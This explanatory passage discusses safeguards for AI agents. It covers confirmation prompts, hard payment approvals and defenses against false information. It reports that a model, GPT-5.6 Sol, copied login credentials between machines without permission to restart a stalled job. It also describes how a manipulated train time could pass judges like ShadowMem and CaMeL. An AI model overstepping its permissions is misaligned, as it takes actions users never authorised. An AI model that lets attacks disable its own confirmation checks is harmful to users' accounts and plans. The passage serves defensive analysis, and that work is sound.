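Another safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before taking risky actions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions and 0.99 on confirming high-stakes messages. However, the model decides when to ask, so an attack that fools it could also stop it from asking. Software that blocks every payment until the user approves it would avoid this weakness.

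Limits and approvals also help when there is no attacker. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, to get a stalled job running, it copied login credentials between machines without permission.

These defenses do little against false information, such as a train time that Evo-Attacker has changed. Planning around the wrong time fits the user's request, so a judge like ShadowMem's would probably approve it, and the planned tool calls in CaMeL would run as usual. The agent has to check the information, for example by comparing the timetable with a second, independent source. A digital signature can only reveal changes made to the timetable on its way to the agent, so the agent could still receive wrong times from the service itself.
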